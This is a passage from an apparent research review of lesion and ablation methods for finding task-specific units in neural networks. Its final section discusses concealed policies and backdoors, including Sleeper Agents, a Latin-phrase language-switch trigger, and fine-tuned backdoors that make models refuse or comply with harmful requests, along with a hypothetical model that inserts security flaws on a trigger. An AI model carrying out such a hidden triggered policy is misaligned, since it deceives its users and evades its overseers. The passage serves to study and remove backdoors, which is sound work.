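Replacing the unit's activity with its average removes the signal, and replacing it with its value for the other statement reverses the signal. Setting it to zero instead creates an extreme "false" signal, because lower activity means "false" in this unit. This pushes the network strongly towards the wrong answer on the true statement and the right answer on the false one. An experimenter who tested only false statements might conclude that the unit had been impairing the network's performance.

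Mean and resample ablation have weaknesses too. The average of two very different activities may be a value the unit never takes. A single resampled value can be unrepresentative, so McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts for each lesion. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) searches for the constant that keeps performance as high as possible, so that the remaining damage comes from the lost information rather than a badly chosen value. No replacement is right for every question, so it makes sense to check whether a result holds under at least two of them. Rushing and Nanda found a case where it did not, in which zeroing an attention head could raise the score of the correct token even though the head was supporting that token.

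### General damage and chance findings

Removing many units may impair a difficult task whatever those units normally do. Matched random lesions, made in the same layers as the real one, estimate this general damage. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, match the types of component as well and define

necessity = (accuracy after the random lesion − accuracy after the chosen lesion) / intact accuracy

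If accuracy is 90% with no lesion, 80% after a random lesion and 35% after the chosen lesion, the necessity is 0.5. That score doesn't show that the units are specific to the task. In the language models Li and Subramani studied, groups of attention heads and MLP blocks often passed this comparison with random lesions, even though lesioning groups chosen for other tasks hurt performance about as much. Lesions of other clusters are therefore also needed as a control.

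Random units may also be less active than the chosen ones, which makes the comparison too easy. For a stricter match, Gong and colleagues took 5,000 random sets of three heads and selected the 16 closest to the main heads in depth, in damage to task performance and in how much they changed the model's output. When they removed these sets, their method ranked the real backups above other heads only 40% of the time, no better than chance. So the backups responded to the loss of particular heads, not to general disruption.

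An experimenter needs more than one random lesion, and how many depends on the number of comparisons. For example, lesioning each of 30 clusters in a network and testing all 46 tasks each time gives 1,380 comparisons. Even if no lesion had any effect, we would expect 69 comparisons to pass a test at the 5% level.

These false positives would look much like specialization. Each cluster would have about two on average, and if the tests were independent, about 27 of the 30 clusters would seem necessary for at least one task. Lesioning different clusters would usually seem to impair different tasks, so an experimenter could find many apparent double dissociations in noise alone.

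The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives about 0.0036%. To reach that, an experimenter would need about 27,600 random lesions, none as damaging as the real one. Controlling the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the reported effects, is less demanding. Ahmad and colleagues limited this rate to 5%. An experimenter can also search for promising clusters on one set of trials, then test only those on new trials and in newly trained networks.

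The clustering method has an advantage here because it predicts where the damage should occur. If each cluster's task variances single out one task in advance, only 30 comparisons are needed, and chance would produce 1.5 positives on average instead of 69.

When accuracy is about 90%, 25,000 trials before a lesion and 25,000 after it are enough to detect a drop of roughly half a percentage point. With that many trials, almost any lesion may have a statistically significant effect, so the size of the effect matters more than its significance.

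### The Donkey Kong transistor

Even a reliable and specific effect can lead to the wrong conclusion about what a part does. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to a device that engineers understand completely, a simulation of the MOS 6502, the 3,510-transistor processor used in several early home computers. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the processor's behaviours.

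The researchers disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each of three games would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games. One could easily call a transistor a "Donkey Kong transistor" if disabling it stopped only Donkey Kong.

Jonas and Kording consider this conclusion "grossly misleading". The transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, and none is specialized for a game. The games happen to differ in which operations they need while starting up. The pattern probably wouldn't generalize to other games.

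Selectivity was misleading too. The activity of some of the transistors examined varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, even though these transistors had no direct role in setting it.

Better statistics would not have solved this problem, because a game uses many operations at once. If lesioning one transistor stopped only one game and lesioning another stopped only a different game, the result would be a double dissociation. It would correctly show that the games depend on different transistors, but not what those transistors do. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single operation.

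Yang and colleagues' tasks are much closer to that ideal. Go and Anti differ only in the direction of the response, so a lesion that impairs Anti and spares Go leaves fewer possible explanations. Disabling a whole cluster also differs from disabling one transistor, although Jonas and Kording doubt that even larger lesions would provide much understanding alone.

### Why lesions are still worth doing

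Most of these problems have practical solutions, whereas recording alone cannot show whether a network uses a signal. Two clusters could have completely separate task variances and both be irrelevant to the output. A double dissociation rules that out and is hard to explain by general damage. Matched random lesions and a second type of replacement make the remaining alternatives less likely.

Artificial networks are also unusually good subjects for lesion experiments because they allow interventions that are impossible in patients with brain injuries. An experimenter can restore a disabled unit exactly, disable it again for part of a trial, or cut only its connections to one other group, as Osako and colleagues did. They can also hold the rest of the network fixed to find out which parts compensate.

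A convincing lesion study therefore reports:

- how the researchers chose the units, and which effects they predicted before the lesion;
- what replaced the units' activity, and whether another replacement gives the same result;
- the size of the effect on every task tested, using a graded measure as well as accuracy;
- the results of many random lesions, matched for number, layer and, where possible, activity;
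- the total number of comparisons, and how the analysis corrected for them;
- joint lesions of groups that might compensate for each other;
- a double dissociation that holds on new trials and in independently trained networks.

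## Do large language and vision models have task-specific units?

Researchers looking for task-specific units in a large language model have to replace much of the procedure that worked in small recurrent networks. A language model has no rule input, so it has to infer the task from the prompt, and a single prompt may require several abilities. There is also no fixed list of tasks, so researchers choose some and decide which belong together. The models are also far larger, often with more than a million units in their MLP blocks, compared with 256 units in Yang and colleagues' network.

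Task variance is also hard to apply to large models, because ordinary prompts differ in length and wording and so have no matching moments at which to compare a unit's activity. A unit can respond selectively to a task without helping to perform it, and lesioning a million units one by one to see which matter would take too long. Several recent studies therefore give each unit an importance score, which estimates how much the model's answer depends on that unit.

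Earlier studies looked for specialized parts in ordinary networks. Dobs and colleagues (2022) trained image networks to recognize both faces and objects, and the networks developed a separate part for each. Csordás and colleagues (2020) learned masks over a network's weights to find those needed for a particular function. Hod, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) treated the weights as a graph, clustered it and lesioned the clusters. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, cite all three as signs that training alone can produce modular networks. They extend the question from faces and objects to 46 tasks in language models. They compute an importance score instead of learning a mask for each task, and group units by the tasks that depend on them rather than by their connections.

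### How an importance score works

The score that Han and colleagues use is called attribution patching. For one task, it works like this:

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ in one detail and have different correct answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =".
2. Run the model on both prompts and record each unit's activity at the last token, just before the answer.
3. Measure how strongly the model prefers the original answer, 101, to the alternative, 102.
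4. Compute the gradient of this preference for every unit, which is the rate at which the preference changes when the unit's activity changes slightly.
5. Multiply the difference between the unit's two activities by its gradient, and add up the results over all the pairs.

For a single pair, the score of unit i is

scoreᵢ = (activity on the original − activity on the alternative) × gradientᵢ

Three invented units show what the score captures.

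| Unit | Original | Alternative | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.8 | 0 |

Unit 2's activity differs more between the two prompts than unit 1's, so its task variance is higher, but the answer hardly depends on it. The gradient in the importance score corrects for this. Unit 3 strongly influences the answer, but its activity is the same for both prompts, so its importance score and task variance are both zero, and both measures miss its influence.

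The method is fast because it computes the gradients for all units together. However, it only approximates each unit's effect, because it assumes that the effect changes linearly with the unit's activity. If the effect levels off, the true effect of replacing unit 1's activity will differ from the estimate of 0.6. Researchers still need to lesion units to check the result.

### Four domains in six language models

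Han and colleagues divided their 46 tasks into four domains, each of which relies on a different network in the human brain. Eight tasks test language, for example by asking for "is" or "are" after a subject. Twenty test formal reasoning, which covers arithmetic, logic and computer code. Nine test physical reasoning, such as whether an object floats, and nine test social reasoning, such as how someone feels after losing a competition. Many of these tasks have never been used in a brain scanner, so the grouping relies partly on what researchers know about each network in general.

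The six models have 24 to 123 billion parameters and come from four families. A model counts as correct on a pair only if it prefers the right answer to both prompts, which would happen 25% of the time by chance. Han and colleagues kept a task for a model if the model reached 60% accuracy on it. They selected the 0.1% of units with the highest scores for each task, which came to between 1,311 and 2,523 units depending on the model.

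To compare two tasks, they divided the number of units that appear in both sets by the number that appear in either. This overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. For two sets of equal size, this means that tasks in the same domain share roughly 23% of their units, and tasks in different domains about 6%. Random sets of this size would share around 0.1%, so tasks in different domains share few units, but more than expected by chance. Clustering the tasks by overlap, without using the domain labels, gave groups that agreed well with the four domains (0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

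Han and colleagues lesioned the top units for one task and tested the model on another, for all 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks. They replaced the units' activity with the activity from the tested task's alternative prompt, a form of resample ablation. The table gives the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Domain | Own units lesioned, other tasks in the domain | Own units lesioned, tasks in other domains | Other domains' units lesioned, tasks in this domain |
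|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Language, formal reasoning and physical reasoning each show a double dissociation from the other tasks combined, most clearly for language. For social reasoning, the differences go the same way but are not statistically significant (p = 0.07 and 0.15), so the only evidence there is a weak selective drop.

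The main result is an average loss of 25.9 points within domains and 2.5 across them, a ratio of about ten. Formal reasoning weighs heavily in the within-domain average because its twenty tasks account for 380 of the 580 combinations. If each domain counts equally, the within-domain loss is about 19 points.

The choice of replacement matters even more. Han and colleagues repeated the lesions in one model, Qwen2.5-32B, with two other replacements. These are the losses within each domain:

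| Domain | Alternative prompt | Average activity | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Replacing the units' activity with its average or zero lowers scores in other domains by only 0.6 or 0.7 points, so the pattern holds. But the effects within domains are much smaller than when the replacement activity comes from the alternative prompt. As Han and colleagues acknowledge, that activity pushes the model towards the wrong answer. The larger effects therefore show that these units can steer the answer, but disabling them leaves most of the capability in place.

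Larger lesions do more damage but are less specific. In the same model, replacing the top 5% of units instead of the top 0.1% raised the loss within domains from 18.3 to 43.0 points, and the loss in other domains from 2.0 to 16.6.

### Could something other than reasoning explain the domains?

Tasks in the same domain use similar words, so the units might separate tasks by vocabulary instead of reasoning. Han and colleagues tested this by clustering the prompts themselves with four measures of similarity in meaning or wording. The best measure reached 0.39 agreement with the domains, half the value for the units. Tasks in the same domain also shared more units than the similarity of their prompts would predict.

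Their other control was GPT-2 small, which does well on the language tasks (77%) but scores only 3% to 9% on the three kinds of reasoning. These scores are below chance because the model tends to rank the same answer higher for both prompts in a pair. In GPT-2, language separated from the three kinds of reasoning, but they did not separate from each other. So the prompts and scoring method do not produce four domains by themselves.

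These controls don't rule out an effect of format. Seven of the nine physical tasks share a template with two solved examples, and a unit that helps the model follow this template could look like a unit for physical reasoning. Three of the social tasks also contain two solved examples, so a simple test would be to check whether those three share more units with the physical tasks than the other social tasks do.

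Han and colleagues do not report lesioning random units. This matters less than it would in a study of a single task, because lesioning the units important to other domains removes the same number of units, mostly from the same middle and late layers, and does little harm.

Han and colleagues also argue that the result helps to explain why specialization arises. Brain activity uses energy, so keeping most cells quiet could be useful. A language model's training doesn't penalize the number of active units. They suggest that separate units instead keep different computations, and the learning of different abilities, from interfering with each other. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Driscoll and colleagues trained their networks with a penalty on activity, so their explanation for why computations align with units doesn't directly apply to language models.

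### Subjects and languages

*Decodable but Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026), from the same month, appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It argues that a capability has its own units only if its training data used distinctive tokens. The study compared two sets of domains in three smaller models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and 939,008 units in total. The first set consists of school and university subjects (quantitative subjects, biomedicine, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science), and the second consists of English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code.

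They measured selectivity, not importance. For each unit, they averaged the size of its activity over the texts of each domain and divided by the total over all four:

share in domain d = average activity in d / sum of the four average activities

A unit with averages of 6, 2, 1 and 1 in four domains has a share of 0.6 in the first. A unit with no preference would have a share of 0.25 in each. Armstrong and colleagues set aside the 0.1% of units with the highest overall activity, because removing them harms performance in every domain. They then zeroed the 2% of units with the highest shares in a domain and subtracted the effect of zeroing the same number of randomly chosen units.

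Between 0.65% and 1.14% of the units had a share above 0.6 for one of the languages or code, but no unit did for any of the subjects. Yet a simple classifier identified a question's subject from the models' activity with more than 85% accuracy. The models evidently represent the subject, but not in units active for it alone.

The lesions for languages and code were highly specific. Armstrong and colleagues measured, in nats, how much worse the model became at predicting text. An increase of one nat means that the model assigns the correct next token a probability about 2.7 times lower, on average.

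| Model | Loss in the lesioned domain (nats) | Loss in the other three (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.82 | −0.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.19 | −0.06 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.37 | 0.01 |

The largest effect was on Chinese in Mistral-7B, where the lesion raised the loss by 8.58 nats, making the correct token about 5,000 times less likely. The same lesion raised the loss on English by 0.01 nats. These are double dissociations, much sharper than those in any other study of language models described here.

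For the subjects, the damage seems less flat than Armstrong and colleagues describe. On a scale from 0 to 1, a lesion lowered accuracy by 0.12 to 0.18 in its own subject and by 0.03 to 0.08 in the others, beyond the effect of the random lesion. The loss was up to 2.4 times as large in the lesioned subject. Some of the damage was clearly general, since lesioning the units for elementary science harmed all four subjects. The result is a weak selective drop that falls well short of a double dissociation.

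Armstrong and colleagues' explanation is that Chinese and English consist of different tokens, so training on Chinese adjusts some weights that English hardly uses. Biology and physics questions share most of their words, so training on them adjusts the same weights. Testing this would require training models on data that differ only in token overlap, which they did not do, so the cause remains an inference.

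The comparison between the two sets is also not entirely fair, because the model had to predict running text for languages but choose the letter of the right answer for subjects. The Spanish and Chinese units are concentrated in the last layers, where a model prepares its next token. Disabling them may stop the model from writing Chinese without affecting much of what it understands.

### Do the two studies conflict?

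The measurements can both be right, because the studies differ in almost every respect.

| | Han and colleagues | Armstrong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 24 to 123 billion parameters | 1.5 to 7 billion parameters |
| Domains | kinds of reasoning, English grammar and word meaning | academic subjects, languages and code |
| Choice of units | effect on the answer | share of activity |
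| Units lesioned | 0.1% | 2% |
| Main replacement | activity from an alternative prompt | zero |

The choice of units probably matters most. Armstrong and colleagues averaged activity over the whole question, so they mostly measured activity while the model was reading. Han and colleagues scored units at the last token, where the model has to choose an answer. The first method would miss a unit that is active in every subject but affects the answer in only one, while the second could rank it highly. Armstrong and colleagues concede that gradient-based methods might find other units.

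Different academic subjects can also require the same kind of reasoning. A biology question and a history question may both require recalling a fact. Clusters in Yang and colleagues' network corresponded more to shared processes than to individual tasks, so one wouldn't expect separate units for two subjects that require the same process.

The broader claims do conflict. Armstrong and colleagues say that separate units form "where and only where" the training data was modular at the level of tokens. Han and colleagues' physical and social tasks are all in English, yet lesioning the physical units mainly harms physical reasoning. Unless the format of the tasks explains this, "only where" is wrong.

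One of Armstrong and colleagues' own results also suggests that tokens alone do not decide which units a task uses. If they did, mathematical word problems written in English should depend mainly on the English units. Armstrong and colleagues tested the lesioned models on 150 such problems. Compared with the random lesion, disabling the code units lowered accuracy by 16 to 24 points in all three models. Disabling the English units lowered it by 13 points in Llama and made little difference in the other two. The dependence on code units fits Han and colleagues' finding that arithmetic and code share units.

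The code units are therefore "detachable" only in a limited sense, because removing them harms mathematics, though not the prediction of English text. In Llama, disabling the Chinese units also lowered the mathematics score by 10 points, but part of that drop could be due to chance, since the test had only 150 problems.

A direct test would apply both methods to the same models and tasks. If importance scores revealed separable units for the academic subjects in Armstrong and colleagues' study, the study's null result would be due to the measure it used. If they didn't, the difference in results would more likely be due to the domains.

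### Languages and cultures

Other studies of languages find much less separation. The usual way to find language-specific units is called LAPE (language activation probability entropy). It records how often each unit is active in each language, rescales these frequencies so that they add up to 1, and computes their entropy:

entropy = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Here pₖ is the rescaled frequency for language k. A unit that is active equally often in three languages has an entropy of 1.10. One that is active for 60% of the tokens in one language and 2% in each of the other two has an entropy of 0.28. The units with the lowest entropy count as language-specific.

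Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, compared this with a measure of importance. Their method distributes the model's output backwards through the layers, giving every unit a share of the credit. They selected units whose credit was concentrated in a few strong cases for one language but not for others. They then zeroed these units in LLaMA2-7B and tested the model in English, Chinese and Vietnamese. The table shows accuracy in percent.

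| Lesion | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| Vietnamese units, chosen by LAPE | 45.5 | 33.8 | 38.3 |
| Vietnamese units, chosen by credit | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 |
| Chinese units, chosen by credit | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 |
| Random units, as many as in the Chinese set | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 |

Disabling the units that LAPE chose for Vietnamese did not harm performance in Vietnamese, so those units were selective for the language but not necessary for it. Disabling the units chosen by credit had a much larger effect, and not only in Vietnamese. All three tests offer four answers, so guessing would score about 25%. This second lesion removed all of the accuracy above that level in Vietnamese, about two-thirds of it in Chinese and half in English.

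Disabling the Chinese set harmed Chinese less than disabling random units did, and it harmed Vietnamese more than Chinese. These results contradict Le and Li's claim that their method consistently beats both alternatives. Overall, Le and Li found graded selectivity but no double dissociation, consistent with their description of the units as "language-selective but non-exclusive".

Armstrong and colleagues found clean separation with a measure based on activity, perhaps partly because they used the size of the activity instead of its frequency and studied different models. But the tests may explain more of the difference in results. A model that can no longer write Chinese will be bad at predicting Chinese text, but it may still be able to choose between A, B, C and D on a multiple-choice test.

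Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, tried to separate a language from the culture associated with it. In four models, they applied the entropy measure first to encyclopedia articles in six languages and then to texts about cultural topics such as proverbs, values and manners. They removed the first set of units from the second to leave those specific to a culture but not to its language. On average, 56.7% of the second set remained.

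They report that changing these units affects how the model handles a culture, independently of its language and of other cultures. The 56.7% figure measures only selectivity, and it depends on the cutoff. They counted only the 1% of units with the lowest entropy as language-specific, so a unit that just missed this cutoff would count as purely cultural. Because the LAPE units mattered so little in Le and Li's experiment, the count alone is weak evidence that a model handles culture and language separately.

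### Four tasks on the same images

None of these studies keeps the stimuli the same across tasks, whereas Yang and colleagues did for Go and Anti. Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026) came close in *From Heads to Neurons*. They gave two models that process both images and text the same 12,000 images with four different instructions: answer a question about the image, read the text in a marked box, write a caption, or say whether a given caption fits. They used the answers to the last instruction to rank captions, a task known as retrieval.

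They compute each unit's importance score in three steps. First, they find the attention heads a task depends on by replacing each head's output with the average output of the other heads. Then they compute how much each unit's output supports the correct answer. Finally, they disrupt the important heads and measure how far this support falls. Units whose support depends on those heads get high scores.

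Zeroing the 1% of units with the highest importance scores for question answering lowered performance on that task by 27% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 37% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Zeroing the same number of random units lowered it by 1% and 2%. Choosing units by any of three rankings based only on activity did much less damage than choosing them by importance score, and removing the units selected by one of these rankings slightly improved Qwen's answers.

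Each task has its own top 1% of units, and a unit may belong to one, two, three or all four of these sets, which gives 15 groups. Most of the units were in the four groups that belong to a single task. The table shows the percentage by which performance fell when Wang and colleagues disabled each of these groups, with LLaVA before the slash and Qwen after it. A negative number means the model improved.

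| Units important only for | Questions | Reading text | Captions | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 5.9 / 14.8 | 1.5 / 1.9 | 1.5 / 2.1 | 1.3 / 0.6 |
| Reading text | −0.5 / −3.4 | 6.5 / 9.2 | −0.4 / −0.9 | −0.6 / −0.3 |
| Captions | 0.5 / 2.4 | −2.0 / −3.8 | 6.2 / 7.4 | −0.2 / 0.1 |
| Retrieval | 0.3 / 2.0 | −2.3 / −2.7 | −2.7 / −2.9 | 2.7 / 1.8 |

Question answering and text reading show a small double dissociation in both models, and captioning shows one with each of them. The retrieval units are less specific, at least in Qwen, where disabling them harmed question answering slightly more than retrieval. Some lesions improved performance on another task, so units that serve one task may interfere with others.

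Lesioning shared units often did more damage than lesioning task-specific ones. In Qwen, lesioning the units shared only by question answering and retrieval reduced question-answering performance by 26%. In both models, captioning performance fell most, by 14% and 16%, after lesioning the units that captioning shared with question answering and text reading. Lesioning the units shared by all four tasks had only modest effects.

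Wang and colleagues compared lesioning the most damaging shared group for each task with lesioning random groups of the same size, which never lowered performance by more than 2.3% on average. They did not match random groups in size to the task-specific groups, which are larger. But lesioning a random 1% of all units never lowered performance by more than 3.3%, and no task-specific group can be larger than that. Size alone therefore can't explain the drops for question answering, text reading and captioning. The drops for retrieval are small, but random lesions hardly affected it.

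A more important gap in the evidence on shared units is that Wang and colleagues tested each shared group only on the tasks that share it. The group that matters so much for question answering and retrieval might also matter for captioning, so these drops in performance don't show whether shared groups are selective for their tasks.

Which units a task needs also depends on the images used to test the model. Many of the images contain writing, which can help with captioning. When Wang and colleagues covered the writing, disabling the units shared by question answering, text reading and captioning reduced LLaVA's captioning performance by 4% instead of 14%. Disabling the units shared only by question answering and captioning reduced it by 11% instead of 5%. Qwen changed in the same way.

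### Units that every task needs

All these studies look for units that matter more for some tasks than for others. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, instead looked for units that matter across tasks. They gave each model four prompts, on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and several languages, and kept the units that were among the most active for all four. They then zeroed more and more of these units, starting with the most active, until the model's performance collapsed. They call the units zeroed by that point "keystone neurons", using "neuron" more broadly than usual to include single channels in the attention layers.

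In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, disabling 90 such units, or 0.007% of the total, was enough to reduce the model's accuracy to zero on all four benchmarks. Disabling 90 random units lowered its general knowledge score only from 71.3% to 70.6%. The same happened in the other models, although one random lesion in Qwen3-8B reduced accuracy in mathematics from 94% to 64%. Repeating the search with other prompts found mostly the same units, with an average overlap of 74% to 97% depending on the model.

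A score of zero on the general knowledge test suggests that the model no longer produces usable answers, not necessarily that it has lost its knowledge. The test is multiple choice with four options, so a model that guessed would still get about a quarter right. In Qwen3-8B, disabling the keystone units also reduced every score to zero but made the model only moderately worse at predicting ordinary text. The units may be necessary for producing a coherent answer to any question.

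This makes it harder to map a model's units by task. If a lesion includes a few keystone units, it will harm every task, and an experimenter who tested only one task would think the lesioned units were specific to that task. Armstrong and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding the most active units in advance.

A search based on differences between prompts could also miss these units. Ji and colleagues found that the units' activity is high but varies little relative to its average, so they may have low task variance or differ little between two prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy fell to zero even when Ji and colleagues held each unit at its average activity.

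## Would a concealed policy have its own units?

Researchers found the specialized units described so far by testing tasks that the networks performed openly. A concealed policy is harder to place because it involves several processes. Suppose a language model writes sound code except when the prompt mentions a certain company, in which case it adds a security flaw. It needs three parts to do this:

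- **Recognition:** something in the model has to respond to the company's name.
- **Choice:** a signal has to make the model follow the hidden policy instead of the ordinary one.
- **Skills:** the model has to know enough about programming to write working code with a flaw in it.

There is no reason to expect the three parts of a concealed policy to be equally separate from the rest of the model. A programmer who can avoid a security flaw knows most of what is needed to add one, so the skills are the least likely part to have their own units.

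### Arguments for and against private units

The main argument for private units is that the two policies require conflicting outputs for almost the same input. Training examples that mention the company push the weights towards flawed code, and all the other examples push them towards sound code. A unit that is equally active in both cases can't help the network tell them apart, so training favours units that are active in only one. Something similar happened in Yang and colleagues' network, where two small groups of units determined which ring of stimuli the network ignored.

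However, the conflict only requires the model's internal state to differ between the two cases, and that difference may be a direction spread over many units. If a choice signal of strength 1 is spread equally over 1,000 units, each unit's activity changes by only about 0.03, which is easy to miss among its responses to everything else. If the rest of the model reads the signal as a weighted sum along that direction, each unit supplies a thousandth of it. Disabling ten units then removes only 1% of the signal, while removing the direction removes all of it.

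The two arguments predict different results for a lesion:

| Part | If it has private units | If it shares units with ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | The trigger stops working, and nothing else changes | The model also gets worse at reading other inputs, or small lesions hardly matter |
| Choice | The model follows its ordinary policy despite the trigger | Removing a direction works better than removing units |
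| Skills | The model attempts the hidden course and fails, but ordinary tasks are unaffected | The same skills fail in ordinary tasks |

A successful lesion of either recognition or choice would make the model behave normally when the trigger appears. To tell which one the lesion disrupted, an experimenter would have to check whether the model's activity still represents the trigger afterward.

### Two strategies in a navigation agent

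A small network can have separate units for two ways of acting in the same situation. In *Goal-directed navigation in humans and deep reinforcement learning agents*, Lan, Hunt and Summerfield (2025) trained 20 recurrent networks to find a goal on an 8 × 8 grid and rewarded them for short routes. Each square contained an object, and the map changed on every trial. The networks had only rough information about the positions of the goal and a few landmarks.

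At each step, the network could choose either a direction, such as "up", or the object on a neighbouring square. Both kinds of action led to the same four squares, but choosing a direction depended on knowing where the goal lay, while choosing an object depended on knowing which objects were next to each other. When both were available, the networks chose directions 73% of the time and switched to objects more often near landmarks and the goal.

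Lan and colleagues then measured how well each unit's activity predicted the network's outputs for the two kinds of action. They called the ten units that best predicted the direction outputs "vector" units, and the ten that best predicted the object outputs "transition" units. The ten that predicted both worst served as an unspecialized control. (A figure caption gives 20 units per group, but the paper's statistics fit ten.)

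Disabling the vector units lengthened the routes most when only directions were available, and disabling the transition units lengthened them most when only objects were. This double dissociation held across the 20 networks. When the networks could choose freely, they chose directions less often after losing the vector units and objects less often after losing the transition units. So lesioning a few units can shift a network from one policy towards another.

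The networks in this experiment used both strategies openly and were rewarded for both, so neither strategy was concealed. The test was also fairly easy to pass. The disabled units had been chosen because they tracked a particular output, so it isn't surprising that disabling them impaired that output. The control units were the ones least related to either output, and disabling randomly chosen units might have done more damage.

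### A trigger planted during pre-training

Most work on hidden behaviour in larger models concerns backdoors, which are concealed policies that someone implants together with a specific trigger. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) was an early defence that combined removing units with further training. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) showed that standard safety training could fail to remove a backdoor from a language model. More recently, researchers have studied which parts of the model a backdoor uses.

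Two of them examined the same family of models, Gaperon. Its developers planted a harmless backdoor during pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from general text. A certain three-word Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French, and another phrase makes it switch to German.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) looked for the attention heads this switch depends on. The researchers gave the model an English text followed by a fake Latin trigger, then replaced one head's output with its average output after the real trigger. If a French continuation became more likely, the head carried information about the trigger. They found the heads for ordinary French the same way, comparing French texts with English ones, and kept the top ten heads from each test.

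The two lists shared between three and six of their ten heads, depending on the model and language. Two random lists would rarely share even one. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the model processes the trigger with its existing language components instead of forming separate ones.

Their lesions support this for German. Disabling the shared heads made German text harder for the model to predict than disabling random heads did, both after the trigger and after an ordinary German passage. We would expect this if the hidden policy and the ordinary skill use the same parts. For French, however, the lesions had no significant effect in the two larger models. The researchers suggest that these models treat French as a default because they saw so much French in training. Without that explanation, the French result would count against the claim that the shared heads matter.

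Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model from beginning to end. They replaced the trigger with noise, which made the model continue in English, and then restored one component at a time to its state with the real trigger. The process has three stages, which correspond closely to the three parts of a concealed policy:

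1. In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather the trigger's nine tokens into the last position of the text. No single head restored more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together restored 20% to 25%.
2. Through the middle layers, a signal stays at that position without any component adding much to it.
3. In the last layer, an MLP block turns the signal into a preference for French words, which accounts for about 62% of the effect. The same block also serves ordinary French.

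Recognition was therefore spread over many heads, and the ability to write French was shared. The signal linking the two may be more distinctive. A simple classifier could recognize ordinary French from the model's activity in every layer, but it classified the triggered state as English in most of the middle layers. Kulumba and colleagues interpret this as a signal at right angles to the one for natural French. But they report that the direction for natural French is poorly defined in those layers, so the geometry remains uncertain.

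There is clearer evidence that the signal matters. Corrupting the last position at any single layer removed nearly all of the preference for French. But this is a very broad lesion, because that position also holds whatever else the model needs to choose its next word. Corrupting it sometimes produced nonsense, and the researchers did not measure the damage to ordinary French. The experiment shows that the signal passes through this position, but not that the signal can be removed without damaging the other information there.

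Another attempt to remove a French trigger used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to represent a model's activity as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a large set. In a late layer of an 8-billion-parameter model, *LLM Forensics* (2026) selected three features that seemed to contribute strongly to the choice of French over English. Removing all three raised the share of French answers from 71% to 77%. Artificially adding any one of them produced French at most 3% of the time. The features probably helped the model write French without controlling whether it did, so selecting features by importance score can pick out those for a shared skill instead of those that control when the skill is used.

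### Backdoors added by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller, more specific dataset, seems to produce more compact backdoors. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) implanted three backdoors in each of two models, using 1,000 examples, 10% of which contained the trigger. The first backdoor made the model refuse to answer when the input contained a fixed phrase. The second made it comply with harmful requests when the input contained a short string of characters, and the third made it mislabel text rewritten as poetry.

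To find the units responsible, they gave every unit a mask that could switch it off, and trained the masks while leaving the weights unchanged. The training rewarded masks that preserved the model's answers to ordinary prompts, made it answer triggered prompts as if the trigger were absent, and switched off as few units as possible. The units included the outputs of weight matrices in the attention layers as well as MLP units.

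The table shows how often the trigger worked before and after the lesion, on prompts like those used in training and on a different dataset. The last column gives accuracy on a general knowledge test. All values are percentages.

| Backdoor and model | Units disabled | Similar prompts | Different dataset | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, Llama | 0.42 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0.4 | 68.8 → 67.2 |
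| Refusal, Qwen | 0.18 | 98.8 → 1.2 | 99.6 → 5.5 | 75.5 → 75.7 |
| Harmful compliance, Llama | 0.13 | 90.6 → 5.5 | 96.1 → 5.5 | 69.4 → 67.9 |
| Harmful compliance, Qwen | 0.13 | 85.6 → 6.3 | 89.5 → 6.3 | 76.1 → 74.6 |
| Wrong label, Llama | 0.14 | 100 → 15.2 | 100 → 30.1 | 69.7 → 66.4 |
| Wrong label, Qwen | 0.08 | 100 → 10.9 | 100 → 6.6 | 77.2 → 76.3 |

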